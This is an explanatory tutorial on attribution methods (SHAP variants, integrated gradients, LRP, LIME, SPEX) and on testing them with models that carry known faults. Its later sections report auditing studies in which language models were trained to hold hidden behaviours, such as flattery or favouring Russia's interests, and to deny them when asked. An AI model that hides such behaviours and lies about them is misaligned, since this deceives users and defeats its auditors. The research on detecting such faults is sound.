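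The same researchers later attributed the flaws to the *value function*, the *v*(*S*) in the Shapley formula, rather than to Shapley's way of dividing credit. Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the average output that SHAP uses with a function that equals 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. In their example, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts the same value function and also attributes the flaws entirely to the old one.

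The new scores can be harder to compute, even for some models with fast algorithms for ordinary SHAP. They also measure only a feature's role in the classification, so they can miss other effects on the output. In the X-ray example, the tag alone keeps the output above the threshold for pneumonia, so the tag would get a score of 1 and the cloudy patch would get zero. With the tag painted over, the patch still raises the output from 0.10 to 0.30, but an engineer who saw only the new scores might conclude that the network ignores the lungs. The ordinary Shapley value of 0.20 at least shows that the patch has some effect.

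*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argued that the game used to compute Shapley scores does not match the uses people have for them. A new value function can make the game fit one use better, but the developer still has to know which use that is.

### Choosing a check

The axioms limit how a method may divide credit, and they do not certify the answer to a debugging question. Each question needs its own check:

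| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the tag affect the output for this X-ray? | Paint over it in several ways and rerun the network |
| Would a slightly larger payment look more suspicious? | Run the model on a few nearby amounts |
| Does the tag guarantee a report of pneumonia? | Use a verifier, or search for a tagged X-ray with a low output |
| Would a retrained network rely on the tag too? | Retrain with several seeds and repeat the first check |

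None of these checks requires an exact score, but the engineers can't test every combination of regions in an X-ray, so they need an attribution to suggest where to start. An estimate of 0.40 for the tag is as useful for this as the exact 0.45, because either would lead them to paint over the tag. If the estimate were so poor that the tag ranked tenth, they might run nine useless tests first, or give up before they reached it.

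## Choosing an approximate attribution and its computing budget

Before engineers run an approximate method, they must choose which output to explain, which parts of the input to score, and what will replace a missing part (the baseline). The method estimates what these choices define, so extra computing can't make up for a badly chosen baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and that researchers who publish scores should state them.

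### The output

The engineers can explain the X-ray network's probability or its log-odds. If they explain the probability, regions that matter can get very small scores when the output is near 0 or 1. A region that raises the probability from 0.98 to 0.99 scores only 0.01, but it raises the log-odds by 0.70, compared with 0.41 for a region that raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.60. If the engineers want to find everything the network responds to, the log-odds are usually the better choice.

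A language model is harder to explain because each token it generates becomes input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", but the meaning comes from "black". If the attribution scores all the text, the French words get much of the credit. If it keeps the French words fixed and scores only the prompt, the credit goes to "black".

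Nguyen ran integrated gradients on a language model's answers to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question only 25%. The rest went to the standing instructions and to formatting tokens. A developer who wants to know which passage of a document led to a false statement in a summary could wrongly conclude from such scores that the document played no part. When Nguyen scored only the prompt, an average of nearly half of the prompt's five highest-scoring tokens changed. The rankings also depended on whether they were based on a token's raw score, its probability or the logarithm of its probability, with rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 between them.

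To explain a whole answer, developers usually add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. They then alter the prompt and score the original answer again, rather than generating a new one, to measure how the change affects that answer's probability.

### The unit

Most methods need more computation as the number of units grows, so developers should choose the largest unit that still lets them answer their question, such as a region of an X-ray instead of a pixel. Units that match real objects also help. If a grid line runs through the metal tag and the network can recognise either half, hiding one half barely changes the output, and the attribution is split between the two halves.

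For text, the units can be words, sentences or whole documents. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) scores the passages that a system retrieves before answering a question. With about ten passages and 50 random orders, the scoring takes up to 500 runs. A developer who wants to explain a single answer might as well run all 1,024 subsets of ten passages and get exact scores.

A team can also start with large units, such as sentences, and divide only the important ones. However, it may then miss a word that matters in combination with another sentence, because the sentence containing that word has a low score.

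### The baseline

Common baselines include a black image, the average input, a random training example and a blurred copy of the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) recommends a baseline for which the model's output is near zero, because the scores then add up to roughly the output being explained.

That isn't enough for every purpose, because a feature that looks the same in the input and the baseline gets almost no credit, as the tag did when the baseline came from the tagged hospital. On an X-ray, air around a collapsed lung is nearly black, so integrated gradients with a black baseline would give it a score near zero even if the network relied on it. A grey or blurred baseline would avoid this. Averaging over many baselines makes the scores depend less on any one of them, but it multiplies the computation.

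### Inputs the model never saw

If a network was trained on X-rays without black squares, adding the squares may itself change the network's output, just as unfamiliar blanks may change a language model's output. Researchers call the resulting distortion *missingness bias*.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give an example in which a network correctly reports a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the network reported a healthy brain, although the tumour was still visible. An attribution based on blacked-out scans like these could credit those irrelevant parts with the diagnosis.

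To measure the bias, researchers compare how often the network outputs each class on full and masked inputs:

bias = Σ *q*(*c*) ln[*q*(*c*)/*p*(*c*)]

Here *p*(*c*) is the share of full inputs that the network puts in class *c*, and *q*(*c*) is the share of masked inputs. If the network classifies 50% of full X-rays and 20% of masked ones as pneumonia, the bias is about 0.19. The bias is zero if the two shares are equal for every class.

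Developers can fill the gaps with more realistic content, retrain the network on masked inputs, or redesign it to skip missing parts. Generating realistic content may require a second model, which can introduce its own errors. Retraining produces a different network, which is a drawback when debugging the one in use.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction, called MCal, that takes less computation because it adjusts the network's outputs without changing the network. If *z* is the list of raw class scores, the corrected list is *Wz* + *b*. They mask many inputs at random and fit *W* and *b* so that the corrected prediction for each masked input matches the network's prediction for the full input. With two classes, only six numbers need fitting. Because the severity of the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, they recommend a separate correction for each level of masking.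 On eight medical datasets, including chest X-rays, MCal repeatedly reduced the bias more than retraining did, although retraining worked best on brain scans.

Some of what MCal treats as bias is a sensible response to masking, since an X-ray with its cloudy patch hidden should look healthier. The correction may also leave the ranking of regions unchanged. If a network has a single log-odds output, applying the same linear correction at every level of masking multiplies all the Shapley values by the same number. For such a network, only corrections that differ between levels can change the ranking.

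After covering the region with the highest score, the engineers can also, as a control, cover an equally large region that scored near zero. If the output falls just as far, the network is probably reacting to the covering itself.

### Random feature orders

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to sample the orders in which features could be added:

1. Start from the baseline and put the features in a random order.
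2. Switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and run the model after each switch.
3. Credit each feature with the change in output at its own step.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's credits.

In the X-ray example, the tag contributes 0.5 in three of the six possible orders and 0.4 in the other three, so the standard deviation of its contribution is 0.05. The standard error after *M* random orders is the standard deviation divided by √*M*, so 25 orders give a standard error of 0.05/5 = 0.01. The engineers would then know the tag's score to within about 0.02, with 95% confidence. Halving that range would take four times as many orders.

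With three features, running all eight subsets takes fewer runs than sampling 25 orders. With 1,000 features, 25 orders need about 25,000 runs for each baseline input. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes 25 seconds with one baseline and about 42 minutes with 100. The standard error may also be larger than 0.01, because a feature's contribution can vary more when it can interact with more features.

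A team that only needs a lead can often stop much sooner. Here, the tag makes the largest contribution in all six orders, so one order would have been enough to find it.

The contributions within each order add up to the full difference in output, so completeness holds after one order, no matter how inaccurate the individual scores are. The engineers therefore have to judge the error from how much the scores vary between orders.

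### Regression on random subsets

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, gets more out of each run. It runs the model on random subsets of the features, then finds the scores *β*₁, …, *βₙ* that best predict the outputs by simple addition. It minimises

Σ *w*(|*S*|) × [*v*(∅) + Σ_{*i* in *S*} *βᵢ* − *v*(*S*)]²

while requiring the scores to add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅). The weight for a subset of size *s* is

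*w*(*s*) = (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*)]

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of subsets of that size. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, describe the result behind the method: with these weights and every subset included, the best-fitting scores are exactly the Shapley values.

In the X-ray example, all six subsets between the empty and the full one have the same weight. Among scores that add up to 0.70, the total squared error is smallest with 0.45 for the tag, 0.20 for the patch and 0.05 for age. These scores predict an output of 0.55 for the tag alone, where the network gives 0.60, and 0.75 for the tag and patch together, where the network gives 0.70.

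When features are added in random orders, each run helps score at most two of them, the one just added and the one added next, whereas in the regression every run helps determine all the scores.

Most good versions also use *paired sampling*. Whenever they run the model on a subset, they run it on the complement too, which contains all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the outputs for complementary subsets. For example, the tag's score is

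⅓ × (0.80 − 0.10) + ⅓ × (0.60 − 0.40) + ⅙ × (0.70 − 0.10) + ⅙ × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.45

where each bracket compares a subset that contains the tag with its complement. Adding the same amount to both outputs in a pair changes nothing, and paired sampling removes this irrelevant part before the fit. It can occasionally do worse than independent sampling, because it covers fewer unrelated subsets.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduces LeverageSHAP to change which subsets of features KernelSHAP tries. With 100 features, KernelSHAP's basic sampling rule uses about 20% of its runs on subsets that contain one feature or all but one, and 0.4% on subsets of 50. LeverageSHAP picks a subset size, with every size equally likely, and then a random subset of that size. Musco and Witter proved that for *n* features, a number of runs proportional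 to about *n* log *n* is enough for a nearly optimal fit. The scores are close to the true Shapley values if a sum of per-feature scores predicts the outputs reasonably well.

In tests with ten runs per feature on a dataset about crime in US communities, the typical error, as a percentage of the size of the scores, was about 34% for basic KernelSHAP, 15% for the optimised version in the popular SHAP software and 12% for LeverageSHAP. On average over eight datasets, LeverageSHAP had half the squared error of the optimised version.

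Newer methods fit a more flexible function than a sum. *RegressionMSR* trains boosted trees to predict the model's output from the list of visible features. It computes the trees' exact Shapley values, then uses the same runs to estimate a correction for the trees' errors. Fumagalli and colleagues propose *OddSHAP*, which uses boosted trees to find important combinations of features and includes them in a regression. They compared the methods using about 100 runs per feature. The table gives mean squared errors in units of 0.00001, which are comparable only within a column.

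| Method | Image classifier, 16 regions | Review classifier, 14 tokens | Health data, 79 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 12 | 62 | 350 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.5 | 7.7 | 62 |
| RegressionMSR | 1.0 | 3.1 | 24 |
| OddSHAP | 1.3 | 4.6 | 5.8 |

For the image classifier, the typical error was about 0.01 with random orders and 0.003 with RegressionMSR. Either error is small enough to find a large shortcut. OddSHAP had the clearest advantage when the data had many features and the budget was large. With fewer than ten runs per feature, OddSHAP just uses the scores from the trees.

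The results on the health data may overstate how well both newer methods perform, because the model being explained was itself a set of boosted trees. RegressionMSR's tree version, TreeMSR, gave erratic results when Boetius and colleagues tested it on neural networks.

A single run of any regression method doesn't show how large its sampling error is. Checking completeness doesn't show this either, because KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP force the scores to add up to the required total. Engineers can repeat the estimate five or ten times with new random subsets and see whether the top features stay the same.

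### Integrated gradients

If engineers can compute a model's slopes, they can score thousands of features at once. But the slope at the input can miss a feature's contribution. If an output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, the slope at *x* = 2 is zero, even though *x* accounts for the whole difference in output from a baseline of *x* = 0.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*:

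*IGᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

For *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, with the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), the point a fraction *α* of the way along the line from the baseline to the input is (2*α*, 3*α*). The slope with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂, which equals 3*α* and averages 1.5 over the line, so the score of *x*₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope with respect to *x*₂ is 2*α*, which averages 1, so the score of *x*₂ is 3 × 1 = 3. The scores add up to 6, which is the output at (2, 3) minus the output at (0, 0).

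A computer has to approximate the average with a limited number of steps. If it divides the line into ten equal parts and takes the slope at the far end of each, it gets 3.3 for each feature and a total of 6.6 instead of 6. With 100 steps, the total is 6.06. Taking the slope at the middle of each part would give exactly 6 here, even with one step. The gap between the total and 6 is an error check that takes only two extra runs. Individual scores can still be wrong when the gap is small, because errors in different features can cancel.

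Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are usually enough, however many features there are. Each gradient calculation takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary run. For a picture with 10,000 pixels, even a single random order would take 10,000 runs.

The check can fail on modern language models. Nguyen tested a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. As the input moves along the line, the model switches between experts and its output jumps, but the slopes don't reflect the jumps. The median gap was 56% of the difference in output with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen kept the choice of experts fixed, the gap fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200.

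Even so, the scores from the first version were useful for finding important tokens. In 91% of cases, hiding tokens in order of their scores lowered the output faster than hiding them in random order. The size of the gap was a poor predictor of how well a ranking did on this test. A large gap means developers shouldn't treat the scores as exact shares, but they can still test the highest-scoring tokens.

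### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output score and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a neuron's score among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. In the basic version, neuron *i* receives

*Rᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* [*aᵢwᵢⱼ* / Σ*ₖ* *aₖwₖⱼ*] × *Rⱼ*

where *aᵢ* is its activity, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of its connection to neuron *j*, and *Rⱼ* is the score of neuron *j*. If neuron *j* has a score of 0.5 and received 4 from one neuron and 1 from another, they get 0.4 and 0.1. Repeating this down to the input gives a score for every pixel.

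LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, so a team could use it on thousands of X-rays. But it needs access to every layer and a suitable rule for each type of layer. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, because the scores depend on how each network computes it. The total score stays roughly constant from layer to layer, which helps catch programming errors but doesn't show that the pixel scores are faithful. The team has to check their faithfulness by covering the highlighted regions.

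### LIME

LIME hides random parts of the input, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the model's outputs. Copies closer to the original input count for more in the fit, and the user defines "close" by choosing how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance.

In the X-ray example, suppose LIME used only the full input and the three versions with one feature hidden. The scores would be 0.40 for the tag, 0.20 for the patch and 0.10 for age. If LIME gave all eight combinations equal weight, the scores would be 0.45, 0.20 and 0.05. Both sets of scores describe the network correctly, but over different ranges of inputs. KernelSHAP is a version of LIME that takes its weights from the Shapley formula. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that LIME's usual weights can give quite different scores from the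 Shapley weights when a model isn't linear.

Developers can test any such fit on new samples. They hide other random parts, predict the outputs from the fitted formula, and compute

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average output)

An *R*² of 1 means the formula predicts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. If *R*² is low, the model's behaviour over these inputs is too complicated for the formula, and more samples may not help.

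### Long texts

Adding up separate scores for each word works badly when words change each other's meaning. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although each word is usually negative and only the combination is positive.

An *interaction* is the difference between the joint effect of several features and the sum of their separate effects. In the X-ray example, the interaction between the tag and the patch is −0.10, so their joint effect is 0.10 less than that sum. A text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs of words and 166 million triples, too many to test one by one.

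SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, relies on the observation that most interactions in language models seem to be close to zero, which *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found. SPEX describes the output as a sum of terms, one for each important combination of words. Each term has a fixed size, and its sign depends on whether an odd or even number of its words are hidden.

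SPEX uses an error-correcting code, like those that let a phone recover a message from a noisy signal, to choose which words to hide. The chosen patterns sort the possible combinations of words into groups. If only one combination in a group has a large effect, the way the sign of that effect changes from pattern to pattern reveals which words make up the combination. With Kang and colleagues' settings, SPEX needs roughly 3,840 × log₂ *n* runs of the model for a text of *n* words, or about 38,000 runs for 1,000 words. For long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's outputs for newly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that score words separately.

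Another test of SPEX used a small OpenAI model from 2024 and a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle instead of the text. A developer could test this by rewriting the problem with a cart and a switch.

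Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that when several words interact strongly, smaller groups of the same words usually do too. Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, because they can split on one word and then refine the result with others. ProxySPEX has these steps:

1. Hide random sets of words and record the model's output for each.
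2. Train boosted trees to predict the output from which words are visible.
3. Extract the interactions from the trees and keep the largest, often around 200.
4. If it improves predictions, refit the sizes of these interactions to the recorded outputs.

The experiments used between 2*n* log₂ *n* and 8*n* log₂ *n* model runs to score *n* parts of an input. Suppose a document has 2,000 words in 100 sentences. At the lower end of that range, scoring every word takes about 44,000 runs. Scoring the sentences first takes about 1,330 runs, and scoring the 80 words in the four most important sentences takes another 1,010. At a tenth of a second per run, this two-stage search takes about 4 minutes instead of 73.

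ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than a sparse weighted sum. SHAP scores predicted them so badly that *R*² was below zero, but SHAP isn't designed to predict outputs for texts with half their words hidden.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which extracts interactions from the trees much faster and can add a correction for the trees' errors. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets and works with thousands of features. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. With more features, the correction is often so noisy that it worsens the interaction estimates, unless the budget is very large.

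All these methods can miss effects if a model depends on many large combinations of features. Fumagalli and colleagues found that a method that ignores interactions among five or more features worked well on tree models but badly on neural networks for images and text, where such interactions mattered. Developers should therefore check *R*² on new masks for each text they explain, even if the method did well on earlier texts.

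### Matching the method to the question

In the table, *n* is the number of units and a run is one evaluation of the model with one baseline.

| Method | Access needed | Cost for one case | Error check | Suitable debugging question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | Outputs | *n* runs per order | Standard error across orders | Which of a few dozen regions or columns should we test first? |
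| KernelSHAP or LeverageSHAP | Outputs | About 10*n* to 100*n* runs | Repeat with new subsets | Which of a hundred columns account for this alert? |
| RegressionMSR or OddSHAP | Outputs | About 100*n* runs, plus fitting | Repeat with new subsets | Which of two features with similar scores contributes more? |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Gap between the total score and the difference in output | Where in a large picture or long prompt should we look? |
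| LRP | Every layer | One forward and one backward pass | Total score at each layer, then cover the top regions | Does the same corner light up in thousands of X-rays? |
| LIME | Outputs | At least several runs per unit | *R*² on new samples | What does the model respond to near this case? |
| SPEX | Outputs | About 3,840 log₂ *n* runs | *R*² on new masks | Which words matter only in combination, if runs are cheap? |
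| ProxySPEX or ProxySHAP | Outputs | About 2*n* log₂ *n* to 8*n* log₂ *n* runs | *R*² on new masks | Which words or sentences matter only in combination, if runs are expensive? |

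## Testing an explanation method on models with known faults

A small standard error or a high *R*² shows that a method has estimated its scores precisely, but not that the scores will help anyone find a fault. To check whether they do, a team can try the method on models with known behaviour. The quickest test is to scramble the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes. If it does, the team can test the effect of covering the features that the method ranks highest, and then plant a fault and see whether anyone finds it.

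### Why a convincing picture proves little

Developers often judge a heat map by eye, but a map that traces the bird in a photograph does not by itself show that the network recognised the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared popular methods with an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector had no access to the network, yet its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heat maps. On a chest X-ray, it would highlight the ribs, the borders of the lungs and the metal tag, whatever the network was doing.

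### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. After each layer they recomputed the heat map and compared it with the original. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same can't depend on that learning.

Plain slopes changed a lot when the researchers randomised the network's layers, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last image-processing layer. *Guided backpropagation*, which discards negative slopes on its way back through the network and so produces unusually clean pictures, barely changed. With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers, although the scores' signs were scrambled almost at once. Integrated gradients multiplies each average slope by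 the difference between the input and the baseline, so the input image stays visible even when the slopes are random.

A second version of the test used a new network, trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised them. The network could only guess on unseen pictures, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

Other researchers soon disputed how much the weight test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed the test when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text.

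*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) made the most serious criticisms of the weight test. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because it changes completely every time. A faithful map, however, should stay partly the same if only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can either, so the lake should score near zero before and after. Binder and colleagues also covered parts of pictures to see which maps best predicted the change in output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than plain slopes and integrated gradients, almost the reverse of the ranking from the weight test.

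So the weight test is useful for rejecting a method but not for choosing the best one, and researchers still use it to reject methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that after randomising the last three layers of an image classifier, the maps from the SplitLRP method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Given Binder and colleagues' argument, a team should randomise every layer before it rejects such a method. Sarpong and Commey call the weight and label tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still not help with the task.

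### Ablating the top features

Next, the team covers the region with the highest score, separately covers a random region of the same size, and compares how far the model's output falls. For the X-ray with the tag, the cloudy patch and the patient's age, hiding the tag lowers the output by 0.40, the patch by 0.20 and the age by 0.10. A method that ranks the tag first therefore produces a fall of 0.40, compared with an average of 0.23 for a random choice. The team needs to repeat the test on a few hundred X-rays because one is weak evidence.

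Covered pictures are unfamiliar to the network, which can distort the result. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a remedy, which is to remove the top-scoring pixels from every training picture and train a new network. If the pixels mattered, the new network should be much less accurate. But this takes a full training run for each setting, and the new network may learn a different cue. For debugging a particular network, it is better to cover regions in several ways and keep the random control.

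### Planting a fault

To test whether a person who reads the scores will notice that something is wrong, researchers build a model with a fault they have chosen. Ablation can't test this, because it only shows whether the scores match the model's behaviour.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested more than a dozen attribution methods on faults in the data, the model and the test inputs. They used the *structural similarity index* (SSIM) to measure how alike two heat maps were. SSIM is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated noise.

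| Planted fault | How they planted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the training data | All birds on a sky background, all dogs on bamboo | Maps highlighted the background |
| Wrong training labels | Flipped 10% of the labels | Maps for a mislabeled picture looked much the same as with the right label (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Damaged model | Reset the weights, from the top layer down | Guided backpropagation and related methods barely changed |
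| Unfamiliar test inputs | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on other things | Maps often looked similar to those from the right network, though for most methods the ranking of pixels was unrelated |

Attribution therefore worked for the shortcut, where the fault was a visible part of the picture, and was little use for finding wrong labels.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, the model's answers and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median rating for a sound model was 3 or 4, depending on the explanation method. For the model trained on wrong labels it was 1 or 2, mostly because participants could see that the answers were wrong. For the model that relied on a shortcut it was 2 or 3, and some participants still recommended the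 model, even though most said the map had not highlighted what they expected.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Those testers saw pictures that contained the shortcut, but an engineer who doesn't know about the metal tag might happen to look only at untagged X-rays. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder case with three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

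They also checked whether each network had learned the shortcut. They added the signal to pictures that the network had put in other classes and measured how often its answer switched to the signal's class. Networks that switched more than 85% of the time counted as faulty, and those that switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class counted as normal.

The table gives the average SSIM on the hand X-rays. A "tag-only map" is an ideal map that highlights the tag and nothing else.

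| Method | Faulty network, tagged picture, against tag-only map | Normal network, tagged picture, against tag-only map | Faulty against normal network, untagged picture | Faulty network, blurred picture, against blur-only map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain slopes | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

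The first column measures detection, and all four methods did reasonably well on the tag. The second column measures false alarms, and its scores are not much lower, so a developer could easily blame a tag that the network ignores. On the dog photographs, the normal network's plain-slope map was closer to the tag-only map than the faulty network's was (0.76 against 0.71). Guided backpropagation had the best detection score and the most false alarms on hand X-rays, as expected, since it draws edges whatever the network has learned. No method reliably revealed the blur.

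The third column simulates a developer who has only untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert that developer. The figures are less clear-cut, because by their own rule of thumb 0.35 to 0.39 means only weak similarity, so the maps did differ from the normal network's. But someone checking a single network has no normal copy to compare it with, and the maps of two normal networks might differ too.

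They tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example pictures. It revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the bones of the wrist, did not indicate a problem. Rankings of influential training examples revealed the shortcut only if the researcher started from a picture that contained it.

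In the user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. The medians were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
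| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made participants hesitate over the faulty model, but no group rejected it. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it. Just 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, so specialists might do better. Still, the results suggest that these methods are much more useful for confirming a suspected fault than for discovering one.

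### Newer tests on images and language models

Later researchers have varied the strength of the planted shortcut to test whether an explanation tracks how much the model relies on it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes adding a small patch to a growing share of the dog pictures in a training set. As that share rose, so did the share of the attribution that fell on the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tested whether scores for real features shrink as the model comes to rely on a shortcut. On a dataset of faces, the scores from one method, PCBM, grew instead (a correlation of −0.84, where a good method would have a strongly positive one).

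In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted faults in 56 copies of a language model. They trained each copy to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. A second AI model then investigated each copy and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which tries many varied prompts. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one easy group of models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

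The investigator often failed for the same reason as the human testers. In one case, it had summaries that plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic, but it reported flattery. A method can therefore show the right evidence and still not help identify the fault.

Planting a fault in a model doesn't guarantee that the model has it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models passed a check for their planted behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in over half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. If an explanation method doesn't find the planted fault in one of the other six, that may not be a failure of the method.

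### Are planted faults easier than real ones?

The usual objection to these tests is that planted faults are unrealistically easy to find, and there is now good evidence for this in language models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training a model on one narrow topic leaves traces of that topic in its activations, even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed these traces.

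In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same three behaviours in small models, and matched how often each behaviour appeared. The training method still strongly affected how easily tools could detect a behaviour. Blending the behaviour into the model's normal training, which is closer to how real faults arise, often made it harder to find.

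Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours from ordinary use instead of planting them, and found their causes by editing the prompts. For example, a model misjudged the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked another AI model to predict the effects of such edits, with or without three tools that had worked on planted behaviours. None of the tools improved its predictions.

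They have a plausible explanation. A planted behaviour shows up as a concept that is out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. The tools showed both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The experiment was strict because the predictor couldn't rerun the model. A developer can, and the researchers found the causes by doing so.

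A test with planted faults is most informative when a method fails it. If a method can't reveal a large tag that the team planted, the team has little reason to expect it to reveal a subtler fault. Passing shows only that the method can find faults of about that kind and strength. Teams can make the test more realistic by mixing the faulty examples into the normal training data, planting weak faults as well as strong ones, and including a real fault from an earlier version of the model.

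### When methods disagree

Even methods that pass these tests may rank features differently. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that practitioners have little evidence about which explanation to trust when methods disagree.

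Developers can often get that evidence from the model. If LIME ranks the lungs first and SHAP ranks the tag first, they can cover each in turn to see how the prediction changes. Both methods may be right, since they can measure different things or use different baselines. Averaging the two rankings or taking a vote would hide such differences. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong if they use the same bad baseline.

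### Confident readers

Developers may skip such checks because the explanation seems convincing. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use two popular interpretability tools, observing 11 and surveying 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' plots showed.

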